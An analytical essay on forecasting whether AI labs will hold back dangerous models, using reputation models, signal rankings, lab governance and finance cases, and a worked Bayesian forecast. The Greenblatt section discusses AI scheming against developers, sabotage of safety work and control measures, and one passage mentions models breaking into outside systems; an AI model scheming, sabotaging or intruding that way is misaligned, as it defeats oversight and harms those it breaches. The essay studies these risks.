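Suppose every organization is either committed, meaning it values caution for its own sake, or opportunist, meaning it is cautious only when caution suits it. Outsiders cannot tell which kind an organization is. In an easy test, where caution requires almost no sacrifice, committed organizations hold back 95% of the time and opportunists 90%. In a hard test, where caution requires a large sacrifice, committed organizations hold back 80% of the time and opportunists only 20%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

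An observer who starts with even odds learns very little from one cheap act of restraint. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the probability that the organization is committed from 50% to 51%. Ten independent cheap acts give:

(0.95 / 0.90)^10 ≈ 1.72

That raises the probability to 63%. A single costly act has a ratio of 4 (0.80/0.20) and raises it to 80%.

| What the observer learns | Likelihood ratio | Chance the organization is committed | Chance it holds back in the next costly test |
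|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| It held back in one cheap test | 1.06 | 51% | 51% |
| It held back in ten independent cheap tests | 1.72 | 63% | 58% |
| It held back in one costly test | 4 | 80% | 68% |
| It failed one cheap test | 0.5 | 33% | 40% |
| It failed one costly test | 0.25 | 20% | 32% |

One act that requires a large sacrifice from an organization carries about as much weight as 26 independent acts that require little. Ten safety pledges that the same policy team drafts in the same month are closer to one independent act than to ten.

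Failing an easy test is much more revealing than passing one. A lab that does not publish a safety report it has already written has skipped a precaution that nearly everybody takes, and in this model the lab would have to pass 13 easy tests to make up for one such failure.

A forecaster needs the last column of the table. Even after an organization has passed a test that required sacrifice, it has only a 68% chance of passing the next one. This is partly because it may be an opportunist that got through the first test, and partly because committed organizations fail a fifth of the time.

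### The last-round problem

The model assumes that opportunists sometimes hold back even when they lose something by doing so. One possible reason is that they want customers, staff and regulators to trust them later. That reason disappears if they expect no later dealings, which is the last-round problem.

Two papers from 1982 explain how this works, using price wars rather than safety as the example. A chain store has branches in many towns, and a competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open a shop. If one opens, the chain can share the town or start a price war, which hurts both sides. The economist Reinhard Selten had pointed out a problem with the seemingly sensible strategy of starting price wars in the first few towns to scare off competitors in the rest. In the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the chain will share. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in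 the second-last town would scare nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small doubt is enough to reverse this conclusion. Suppose competitors think there is some chance that the chain actually enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to behave as if it did. Let p be the competitors' estimate of that chance, let n be the number of towns left, and let b, a number between 0 and 1, be what a competitor earns if the chain shares. (A price war costs the competitor 1 − b.) A competitor stays out if:

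p > b^n

If b is 1/2, a chance of one in a thousand keeps competitors out as long as more than ten towns remain.

In one of their examples, b is 1/2 and competitors start with a 10% estimate that the chain enjoys price wars. While five or more towns remain, an ordinary chain would fight every challenge, just as a chain that enjoys price wars would, so a fight leaves the estimate at 10%. With three towns left, an ordinary chain fights only a third of the time, so a fight raises the estimate to 25%. In the last town, an ordinary chain never fights.

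An organization that shows costly restraint, like a firm in a price war, gives up money now for the sake of its reputation. If the comparison holds, a long record of expensive good behaviour may not distinguish committed organizations from opportunists when it comes from a time when reputation was very valuable. An observer should count as a cost only the money given up beyond what the organization could expect to gain later from being trusted.

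*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reached similar results with a different model, in which competitors suspect that the chain may be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting. In this model, a firm will pay more to protect its reputation when it expects to use that reputation for longer and when it cares more about future profits. The paper also explains that doubt matters because competitors who were certain of the chain's motives would learn nothing from its past behaviour, however often it had fought.

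A firm that values profits now far more than profits later may stop protecting its reputation long before the end. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a chain store faces possible challengers in one town after another. If keeping a town to itself is worth twice what a price war costs, an ordinary chain gives in to the first challenge when it values profits in the next town at less than a third of profits today. An AI lab that is about to run out of money could be in that position years before crunch time.

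### When the end does not change behaviour

Both models have a final round that everyone can see coming. Real organizations rarely know which round is the last, and this makes a large difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good reputation is worth 10 in each future dealing and that an opportunist could gain 30 by breaking its word now. If the chance of another dealing after each one is q, the expected number of future dealings is:

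q / (1 − q)

When q, the chance that each dealing is followed by another, is 90%, the opportunist expects nine more dealings worth 90 in total, so it keeps its word. When q falls below 75%, it expects fewer than three and gains more by breaking its word. Crunch time could lead an opportunist to break its word both by making the immediate gain much larger and by making the lab's leaders think that whoever wins will no longer need anyone's trust.

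Leaders who do not recognize crunch time when it starts, or who expect ordinary business to continue afterwards, will go on protecting their reputations. Staff and courts can also hurt leaders who expect no future dealings with the public. A lab cannot finish a training run if the engineers who manage it walk out, and a court can punish directors for a decision years after they made it. An observer should therefore ask who could still hurt the lab's leaders during crunch time, and whether the leaders know it.

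The two-type model also leaves out a leader who sincerely wants caution but believes that losing the race would be worse. Amodei recently told CNN that the wrong people would end up controlling AI if Anthropic developed it too slowly, according to *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, responded to this kind of reasoning by saying that if a race is inevitable, you should not take part in it. He also blamed Anthropic for largely starting the latest race to build AI that improves itself.

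A leader who shares Amodei's view might give up a great deal of money for a principle, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but still refuse to give up the lead. The log should therefore record separately whether a lab gave up money and whether it gave up its position in the race.

### The order of the signals

The other signals also deserve weight according to how much harder they would be for an opportunist to produce than for a committed organization. Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for AI labs, so the following order is a judgement.

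| Rank | Signal | Why it belongs here | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Costly restraint | An opportunist would usually have gone ahead | Reputation or necessity may have repaid the cost |
| 2 | Stop authority that someone has used and others have obeyed | It can restrain leaders who want to go ahead | Leaders may replace whoever holds it |
| 3 | Treatment of people who object | It affects whether warnings reach the people in charge | Outsiders see only some of the disputes |
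| 4 | Disclosure of bad news | It gives critics and rivals something to use | The news may have been about to come out anyway |
| 5 | Dependence on growth or outside money | It is hard to disguise and determines how strong the pressure will be | It does not show how the lab responds to pressure |
| 6 | Safety staff and computing power | A lab without them may be unable to act carefully | A lab may have them and ignore them |
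| 7 | Written promises | They give observers a fixed standard | The lab can rewrite them |
| 8 | Leaders' statements | They sometimes reveal what leaders believe | Careful and careless leaders say much the same things |

Restraint that required a sacrifice deserves the most weight because it is the closest thing to the behaviour the observer wants to predict. The other signals matter most when a lab has faced few tests that called for such a sacrifice, or when the tests it has faced are unlike the one ahead.

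### Authority to stop

Stop authority ranks second because it could work even if the leaders are opportunists. An organization chart is not enough to establish that it exists, since NASA's engineers had channels for objecting and still could not stop a launch.

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had full formal authority to do this. It answered to the nonprofit's mission, and investors had no vote. But within three days, Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them also stood to lose money, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86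 billion. Within five days, the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

Sam Altman's dismissal did not test whether OpenAI would hold back a dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for a later board concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. The directors also explained their decision poorly. With a specific safety finding to show the staff, they might have kept more of them on their side.

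Even so, the power to dismiss a chief executive makes a board's other powers credible. An executive who knows that the staff and the main investor will reverse a dismissal has less reason to obey an order to delay a product. In the last-round argument, staff are a possible check on a lab's leaders, but here they took their leader's side. An observer should therefore ask what employees would lose financially if the lab slowed down before relying on those employees to resist a reckless decision.

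OpenAI has since given a board committee the power to delay releases. This will become a strong signal once the committee has used the power against management's wishes, the company has obeyed, and the committee's members have kept their seats. Finding out who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would help. If managers made the decision and the committee agreed, the case belongs under costly restraint and is weak evidence of what happens when the two disagree.

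### What happens to people who object

Employees usually know about a shortcut before outsiders do, so a lab that punishes objections removes one of outsiders' best sources of information. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

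Altman said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel their equity. OpenAI did correct the practice, but only after the press had exposed it. Until then, anyone who took former employees' silence as a good sign was relying on evidence OpenAI had helped to create.

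Anthropic had put similar clauses in some of its severance agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Offering extra money for silence is less coercive than threatening to take back what someone has already earned, but both make a lab look better than it is.

Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 was a much more public test. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic equity is a good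 reason to think he was sincere.

A forecaster should treat Coxon's resignation as an informed person's prediction about crunch time. Though sincere, it is not strong evidence of past misconduct, because he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure would make it do later. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he regards Anthropic's efforts as genuine but thinks no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

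The response inside Anthropic is more informative about the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the risk of AI killing everyone at more than 10% within a decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as adding that the company was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem for superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account broadly accurate. People who expect punishment seldom write such things under their own names while their employer is preparing to sell shares. The signal will be stronger if all three still have their jobs and influence a year later.

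Anthropic's official reply was more ordinary: the company told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) objected that this agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable and Amodei's plan did not involve halting training. The objection was fair at the time, five days after the resignation. Anthropic's decision in November to stop releasing new advanced models makes "changed nothing" harder to defend, though the decision falls well short of what Coxon wanted.

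OpenAI declined to comment on Coxon to several news outlets, but it soon had to respond to a resignation of its own. David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, left after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also argued that the company's method of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

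Robinson's account is more useful to a forecaster than Coxon's. He had taken part in a dozen launches, when the company is under pressure, and he described a routine he had seen repeatedly rather than one he feared. His essay also appeared just after OpenAI had paused training and shelved a model, so the company's recent restraint had not changed his mind. But one person's description of a culture is hard to check, and OpenAI's answer was too general to settle specific points. A list of the launches at which testers asked for more time, and how much they got, would be better evidence than either.

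Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. TechCrunch, which covered Robinson's departure, did not report any connection between it and the dismissals. Companies have legitimate secrets, and leaking them can justify dismissal. The dismissals would count against OpenAI if the researchers had tried to raise a safety problem internally and been ignored, or if the company tolerated leaks that made it look good.

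Counting resignations is a poor way to compare labs. If one lab has 300 safety researchers and six resign in protest, it has lost 2% of them. If another has 20 and loses three, it has lost 15%, yet the larger lab will get twice as many headlines. A lab will also have no protest resignations if it employs no one who would resign over safety.

### Bad news, money and resources

Disclosure is the strongest evidence of candour when nobody else was likely to reveal the information. OpenAI's account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is weak evidence because the victim also knew about it. Its admission that Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model is stronger evidence, since few outsiders could have found that out. So is Anthropic's unflattering figure of 6% for the share of its research compute that went to safety. Revising a safety framework without announcing it is evidence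 against candour.

The observer should record an incident separately from its disclosure. A serious incident may be evidence of weak controls, while publishing it is evidence of honesty. Otherwise the labs that report most will look worst, and other labs will learn not to report.

Dependence on money differs from the other signals because it describes the pressure a lab will face. It belongs in the ranking because leaders can't easily fake it, and because the banks that did badly in both crises had all borrowed heavily short-term and grown fast. Suppose a lab has $12 billion in cash, earns $4 billion a month and spends $5 billion. Its cash will last 12 months, or only six if holding back a model cuts its revenue to $3 billion a month. A second lab with the same revenue and spending but four times the cash could hold back for two years. The two labs might therefore make opposite decisions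 even if their leaders had identical values. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing to sell shares to the public, so observers will soon have better figures for this signal.

Changes in the staff and computing power a lab gives to safety reveal more than the totals. If safety's share of computing power falls before each launch and recovers afterwards, the lab treats safety work as something it can postpone. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to safety research, but the team reportedly never received that much.

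### Promises and statements

Written promises rank near the bottom because most leading labs have made them and every lab in Zhu's comparison has weakened some. They deserve more weight when someone other than the lab can enforce them. A lab can face legal consequences for breaking a customer contract or a settlement with a state attorney general, but it can quickly replace a policy on its own website.

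Leaders' statements deserve the least weight, because an opportunist who wanted friendlier regulators could make the same ones. At the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 people in the technology industry, including Amodei, called on the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, The Straits Times reported. In September, he said that spending an extra year or two on safety research before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk" that something goes seriously wrong, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Around the same time, Anthropic said it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted.

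A statement is more credible when it makes the speaker look worse. For example, a leader who only wanted to appear cautious would not have said, as Amodei did, that moving too slowly would leave the wrong people in control. His remark suggests that Anthropic will be reluctant to hold back alone if it would lose its lead by doing so, and it deserves more weight than repeated calls for everyone to slow down.

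### Signals staged for an audience

Labs can use any ranking like this one to learn which signals to imitate. In the two-type model, opportunists held back in 20% of costly tests. If they held back in 60% when they knew that legislators and journalists were watching, the likelihood ratio for costly restraint would fall from 4 to about 1.3 (0.80/0.60). Observing restraint once would then raise the probability that the organization is committed from 50% to only 57%, instead of 80%.

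A delay is the easiest signal to stage. A lab can announce that it is holding back a model for safety when the model was not ready anyway, or it can name a launch date it never expected to meet and then postpone it. The lab's earlier commitments help show whether a delay was staged. If it had already rented computers to serve the new model, promised it to large customers or paid for advertising, it probably meant to launch. Without such commitments, the lab may have given up nothing by delaying.

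How the news came out also matters. A newspaper, for example, revealed that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If an organization instead announces its decision in a press release with quotations from grateful officials, an observer should look harder for what it gave up.

However, skilful publicity does not prove a sacrifice is fake. Sceptics noticed that The Wall Street Journal published an article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts that write about AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. paddo takes this as a sign that Coxon had arranged the coverage in advance, and points out that Amodei's essay had a coordinated launch too. Planning an announcement is normal. Coxon would still have lost his unvested equity, and the planning does not explain why people still employed at Anthropic agreed with him.

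Organizations find it harder to keep up a show of care where they expect no one to look. The New York garages were lenient mainly where cheating was easy. Similarly, a lab might test its flagship model for weeks but rush the checks on a cheaper model, or on one that only its own researchers will use. An observer who finds the same care in both places can raise the ratio for costly restraint back towards 4.

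Signals that last also deserve more weight, because a staged sacrifice tends to end when people stop paying attention. Anthropic's pause on releasing advanced models will be much better evidence if it continues after rivals have launched better products and reporters have moved on. A step that the lab can't take back, such as giving outside evaluators the right to publish their findings without permission, is even better evidence. A forecaster can also publish the criteria for judging a lab without announcing which minor releases will be checked, just as tax authorities publish their rules but not the list of people they will audit.

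## Making a forecast: adjustments and a worked example

An observer who has weighted a lab's record still has to decide how well it predicts behavior in crunch time, when conditions may differ from those of every earlier test. Some differences make the record less informative, so its likelihood ratio should move closer to 1. A difference that makes restraint harder or easier for every lab should change the base rate instead.

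| What may differ | Likely effect on restraint | What to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| The lab can use a model internally without outsiders knowing | Less restraint, and harder to check | Give less weight to past delays of public releases |
| AI research moves faster | Less, because a pause of the same length gives up more progress | Base rate |
| The lab needs fewer employees | Less if staff would have objected, more if they would have pushed for speed | Weight of signals that depend on staff |
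| Governments get involved | Could go either way | Base rate, once there is a specific law or order |
| New leaders or owners take over | Could go either way | Weight of the record, if control has really changed |
| The lab owes more money | Less | Base rate |
| The law regulates safety frameworks | Slightly more | Weight of written promises |

### Changes inside the lab

A lab's past delays of public releases are weak evidence of how it will handle internal use of its models. It eventually has to tell customers something about a delayed product, but it owes them no explanation for a model it never planned to sell. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged that misaligned models were more likely to cause a catastrophe through its own use than through customers' use. It also described how it reviews models before internal use and monitors them afterwards.

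Outside evaluators can see more than the public, but they cannot always publish it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers. That is a sensible reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

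METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a lab that stops for 90 days gives up 180 days of progress at the old pace. Across the whole range, it gives up between 117 and 270 days.

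A lab may also recognize the change late. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI speeding up progress enough to fit two years' worth into one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of what Anthropic told investors about this threshold. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it acknowledged that this had already happened. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

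METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from its models was then low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not crossed the threshold. A forecaster should therefore measure time from when somebody reports a crossing, because the date of the crossing may remain in dispute.

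Employees lose influence as AI takes over their work. A training run that needs 200 engineers may stall if 40 refuse to help, but if AI systems do most of the work and 15 people supervise them, the lab may be able to replace everyone who refuses. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Such employees have more influence while their employers still need them. But staff do not always favour caution, and those with valuable shares may press for a quick release.

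### Governments and owners

A government worried about China might press a lab to keep going, while one alarmed by an incident might order every lab to stop. An order to every lab would make restraint much easier, because no lab would lose its place to a rival. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the labs' own proposals for a slowdown depended on cooperation and, to some extent, regulation. It also reported that the White House did not want the United States to lose its edge over China. An observer can make separate forecasts with and without an order to every lab. The question should also specify whether a government-required delay counts as holding back.

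New owners matter less if they cannot control the decision. Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026, but its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by the founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board. Public shareholders therefore can't simply vote to release a model.

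The trust is a weaker check than this suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it resembles a good governance body more than an AI safety body. If so, the founders' past decisions remain the best guide to Anthropic's behaviour while the founders stay. If they left, that would be a reason to give the record less weight, although the banks' records predicted their losses just as well after a change of chief executive.

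Anthropic's business plan also gives it a strong reason to use new models internally. By Mowshowitz's reading, the plan centres on having AI improve AI, and the company told investors it would lose to rivals if it did not achieve this. If Anthropic kept a dangerous model from its researchers as well as its customers, it would interrupt the work the plan depends on, in addition to delaying some sales.

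### What the labs owe

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

Most of the payments are years away. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), about $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due by 2045. About $213.8 billion of the total is under agreements that allow termination or depend on conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money.

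Anthropic could probably afford a 90-day delay. A quarter of the first year's payments is about $17.5 billion, and Mowshowitz puts the company's cash before the share sale at $131 billion. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), although selling shareholders may have received part of it. During a delay, the company would also still earn some revenue from the models it already sells.

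The pressure grows over a longer period. The payments due by the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue must grow by more than half just to cover these payments. A pause would not reduce the bill much, because the contracts with Google and Amazon generally require minimum payments even if Anthropic uses less computing power. But Anthropic could use the spare capacity for safety research.

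These long contracts are less fragile than the short-term loans that hurt some banks, since the suppliers cannot all leave in a panic. But Anthropic also spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter. It named this expense as one of the main reasons its $974 million second-quarter operating profit turned into a $567 million loss.

Observers know less about Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI has not published a comparable securities filing. In November 2025, Altman gave a rough figure of $1.4 trillion for its commitments over eight years, but the plans may have changed since. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, but that is money coming in, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's commitments. To rank the labs by financial pressure, an observer would need each company's cash, revenue from existing models and payments due within a year.

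### Legal duties in California and the European Union

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they make a "material modification" to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. As Zhu points out, neither requires a developer to identify every commitment it has changed, and the California law does not define "material modification".

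These duties make it riskier for a lab to ignore a published promise, but the lab can still rewrite it. A lab in California could relax a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change three weeks later. Zhu also found that Anthropic had published a list of changes to the framework it uses for legal compliance but had withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the list against them.

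The penalties differ greatly. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, an amount Anthropic earned in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which could make secret use harder. An observer can give a written promise somewhat more weight when breaking it could lead to a large fine, but should check whether the lab can still change the promise.

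### Greenblatt's argument about safety cases

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who criticized Anthropic's late change to its security standard, made a broader argument about the labs' chances of making high-assurance safety cases. These are structured arguments, which an auditor can check, that a system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. He proposed limiting the total risk from a company over its lifetime to 0.25%. He thinks leading companies have less than a 20% chance of making such a case if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work.

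The first obstacle is theft of the model weights. Greenblatt thinks a convincing safety case would require a company to protect them against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He doubts any company could do this within four years, especially without severely reducing its productivity.

A company would also have to show that its AI was not scheming, meaning pretending to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. Even if all the evidence looked favourable, Greenblatt could imagine lowering his estimate of scheming only to about 3%. Reaching 0.25% would require a further reduction by a factor of about twelve. A company could try to get there with control measures, which limit the harm a scheming AI could do. But he thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that a company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction without becoming uncompetitive.

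Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work. On Greenblatt's optimistic assumptions, a company might have one year with AI that makes research labour three times as fast and another with AI that makes it ten times as fast. After delays and other losses, this would add about six years of safety work. Most of the gain would come from the faster systems, which might be scheming, so the company would first need evidence that they were not sabotaging the work.

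Greenblatt expects companies to delay only briefly, not to wait until they have solved these problems. A pause could last many years and end a company's chance of remaining among the leaders. Executives who think their company is more responsible than its rivals may decide they can do more good by staying in the race, and executives at less responsible companies may believe the same. Greenblatt thinks a notably responsible company would often be right to continue. He thinks companies probably wouldn't stop even if they thought they were imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe each year, but that some would pause if their executives believed the risk was above 50%.

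One of his supporting points has since weakened. He had treated the labs' silence about slowing down as evidence that they would not do it, but in September 2026 the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported. Their proposals still depended heavily on joint action, and OpenAI's delays that year lasted only weeks. Anthropic's pause in general releases would be better evidence against his prediction if it continues for many months.

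Another objection is that 0.25% is too strict to be useful. A company that cut its risk from 10% to 2% would have done something valuable but would still be far above the limit. Greenblatt thinks a 5% limit is more achievable but would probably still require protection against theft by powerful states. He also doubts that it would change most companies' behaviour much.

Clear evidence of danger could persuade a company to stop. Greenblatt allows for this exception, and OpenAI's pause after its models broke into outside systems in July 2026 partly supports it. But OpenAI resumed its largest training run within weeks, without the kind of safety case he describes.

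How long a lab would wait is hard to learn from public discussion. An employee who answered candidly might make the company look reckless, and campaigners may avoid discussing safeguards that demand little of a lab for fear of lowering expectations. Both have reasons to talk about stronger measures than the lab is likely to adopt. But legislators who accept Greenblatt's prediction too readily might stop asking labs to wait, which would help make the prediction come true. His argument is also a reason to favour rules that bind every lab, although he doubted that governments would act in time.

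A lab could delay a model's release by 90 days and still not meet Greenblatt's standard. His estimate of less than 20% therefore cannot be the starting point for forecasting a 90-day delay, which is a much easier test.

### A forecast for an imaginary lab

An imaginary lab is three months ahead of its closest rival. If the lab or an outside evaluator reports by 31 December 2027 that one of the lab's models has crossed the lab's own danger threshold, will the lab keep that model from customers and out of its AI research for the next 90 days? Staff may still run the model to test it or build its safeguards. Holding it back could use up the lab's whole lead.

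The forecast starts from an assumed base rate of 20%. With so few comparable cases, the starting rate depends heavily on which ones the observer includes. Laplace's rule of succession, a common method for small samples, adds one success and one failure to the count. If labs had held back in one of eight comparable cases, the rule would give:

(1 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 20%

The starting rate would be 10% with no successes in eight cases and 40% with three. A disagreement about whether two or three of the delays counted could therefore change the rate by a factor of two or more.

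The lab's record contains three relevant facts. It once delayed an important product at real cost, and its safety board once used its authority to stop a release. It also weakened a written commitment without identifying the change. The observer assigns ratios of 2 to the delay, 2 to the use of stop authority and 0.7 to the silent weakening. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, multiplying everything gives:

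1/4 × 2 × 2 × 0.7 = 0.70

Odds of 0.70 to 1 are a probability of 41%.

The observer then learns that the safety board had ordered that same delay. The delay and the board's decision are one event, so multiplying their ratios counts much of the evidence twice. The board's role still adds something, because it shows that managers obeyed an order to stop. The observer therefore gives the whole event a ratio of 2.5:

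1/4 × 2.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.44

This gives 30%.

The earlier delay also took place under easier conditions. It affected only customers, and the nearest rival was further behind. The observer decides to give the evidence half its normal weight. Because likelihood ratios multiply, this means halving the logarithm of the combined ratio, or taking its square root:

√(2.5 × 0.7) ≈ 1.32

1/4 × 1.32 ≈ 0.33

The final estimate is 25%, which depends on a judgement to use a weight of one half. Full weight would give 30%, and no weight would give 20%. The observer could also argue that the silent weakening should keep its full weight, because it concerns the promise that will apply in the coming test. Discounting only the favourable evidence would give 22%.

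| Starting rate | Treating the delay and the board's order as separate | Treating them as one event | Giving the evidence half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 16% | 13% |
| 20% | 41% | 30% | 25% |
| 40% | 65% | 54% | 47% |

The starting rate affects the final answer more than everything the observer learned about this lab. An observer with a spare hour would do better to look for other comparable cases than to debate whether a ratio should be 2 or 2.5. An honest report would give the estimate as "about 25%, or between 13% and 47% depending on the starting rate".

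Splitting the question into two parts helps check the estimate. If the lab has a 50% chance of keeping the model from customers, an overall estimate of 25% implies that it would also keep the model out of its own research in half of those cases. An observer who expects this in only 10% of those cases should estimate 5% overall. A gap this large would suggest that the 20% starting rate came from cases in which labs delayed a release but kept using the model themselves.

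### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far a forecast was from the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the lab holds back and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 25% scores 0.0625 if the lab does not hold back and 0.5625 if it does.

| Forecast | Score if the lab holds back | Score if it does not | Average score if the true chance is 25% |
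|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 | 0.190 |
| 25% | 0.563 | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| 41% | 0.348 | 0.168 | 0.213 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Forecasters score best on average when they state the probability they believe. But a single outcome is very weak evidence of their skill. If the lab holds back, the forecaster who double counted and reached 41% will score better than the one who reached 25%, even if 25% was the correct estimate.

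If the true chance were always 25%, forecasters would need about 120 independent questions before the average difference between the scores of a 25% forecast and a 41% forecast reached twice its standard error. Distinguishing 25% from 20% would take more than 1,000. Nobody will get that many tests of AI labs in crunch time, so forecasters should also practise on smaller questions that resolve sooner, such as whether a lab will publish a model card on release day, deliver a risk report on time or hold back a less important model for a month.

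Forecasters should compare their average score with the score they would have got by forecasting the base rate every time. If studying each lab's record does not improve on the base rate, they are giving the record too much weight or misreading it.

### What to write down and when to update

Before the trigger, the observer should write down the exact question, who will decide the answer, and the cases behind the starting rate. The observer should also give a reason for each ratio, note which facts come from the same event, explain the discount for differences in crunch time, and include a copy of the lab's current framework.

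The wording should also cover borderline outcomes, such as the lab giving the model to a few trusted customers, or using it to write code for its successor while describing this as testing. If outsiders can't establish what happened inside the lab, the answer should be "unresolved", because treating a lack of evidence as proof of restraint would reward secrecy.

The next table shows how new evidence could change the 25% estimate. The ratios are illustrative and already allow for differences in crunch time.

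| New observation | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive gives another speech in favour of caution | 1.05 | 26% |
| The lab holds back a lesser model for a month while a rival sells a similar one | 1.5 | 33% |
| The lab promises a large customer the new model by a fixed date | 0.7 | 19% |
| Managers replace the safety board's members after a dispute about a release | 0.5 | 14% |

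Some news requires a new starting rate. If the rival closes the gap to one month, or a law requires every lab to stop at the same threshold, the old comparison cases no longer fit. The observer should choose new ones and then apply the evidence about this lab again.

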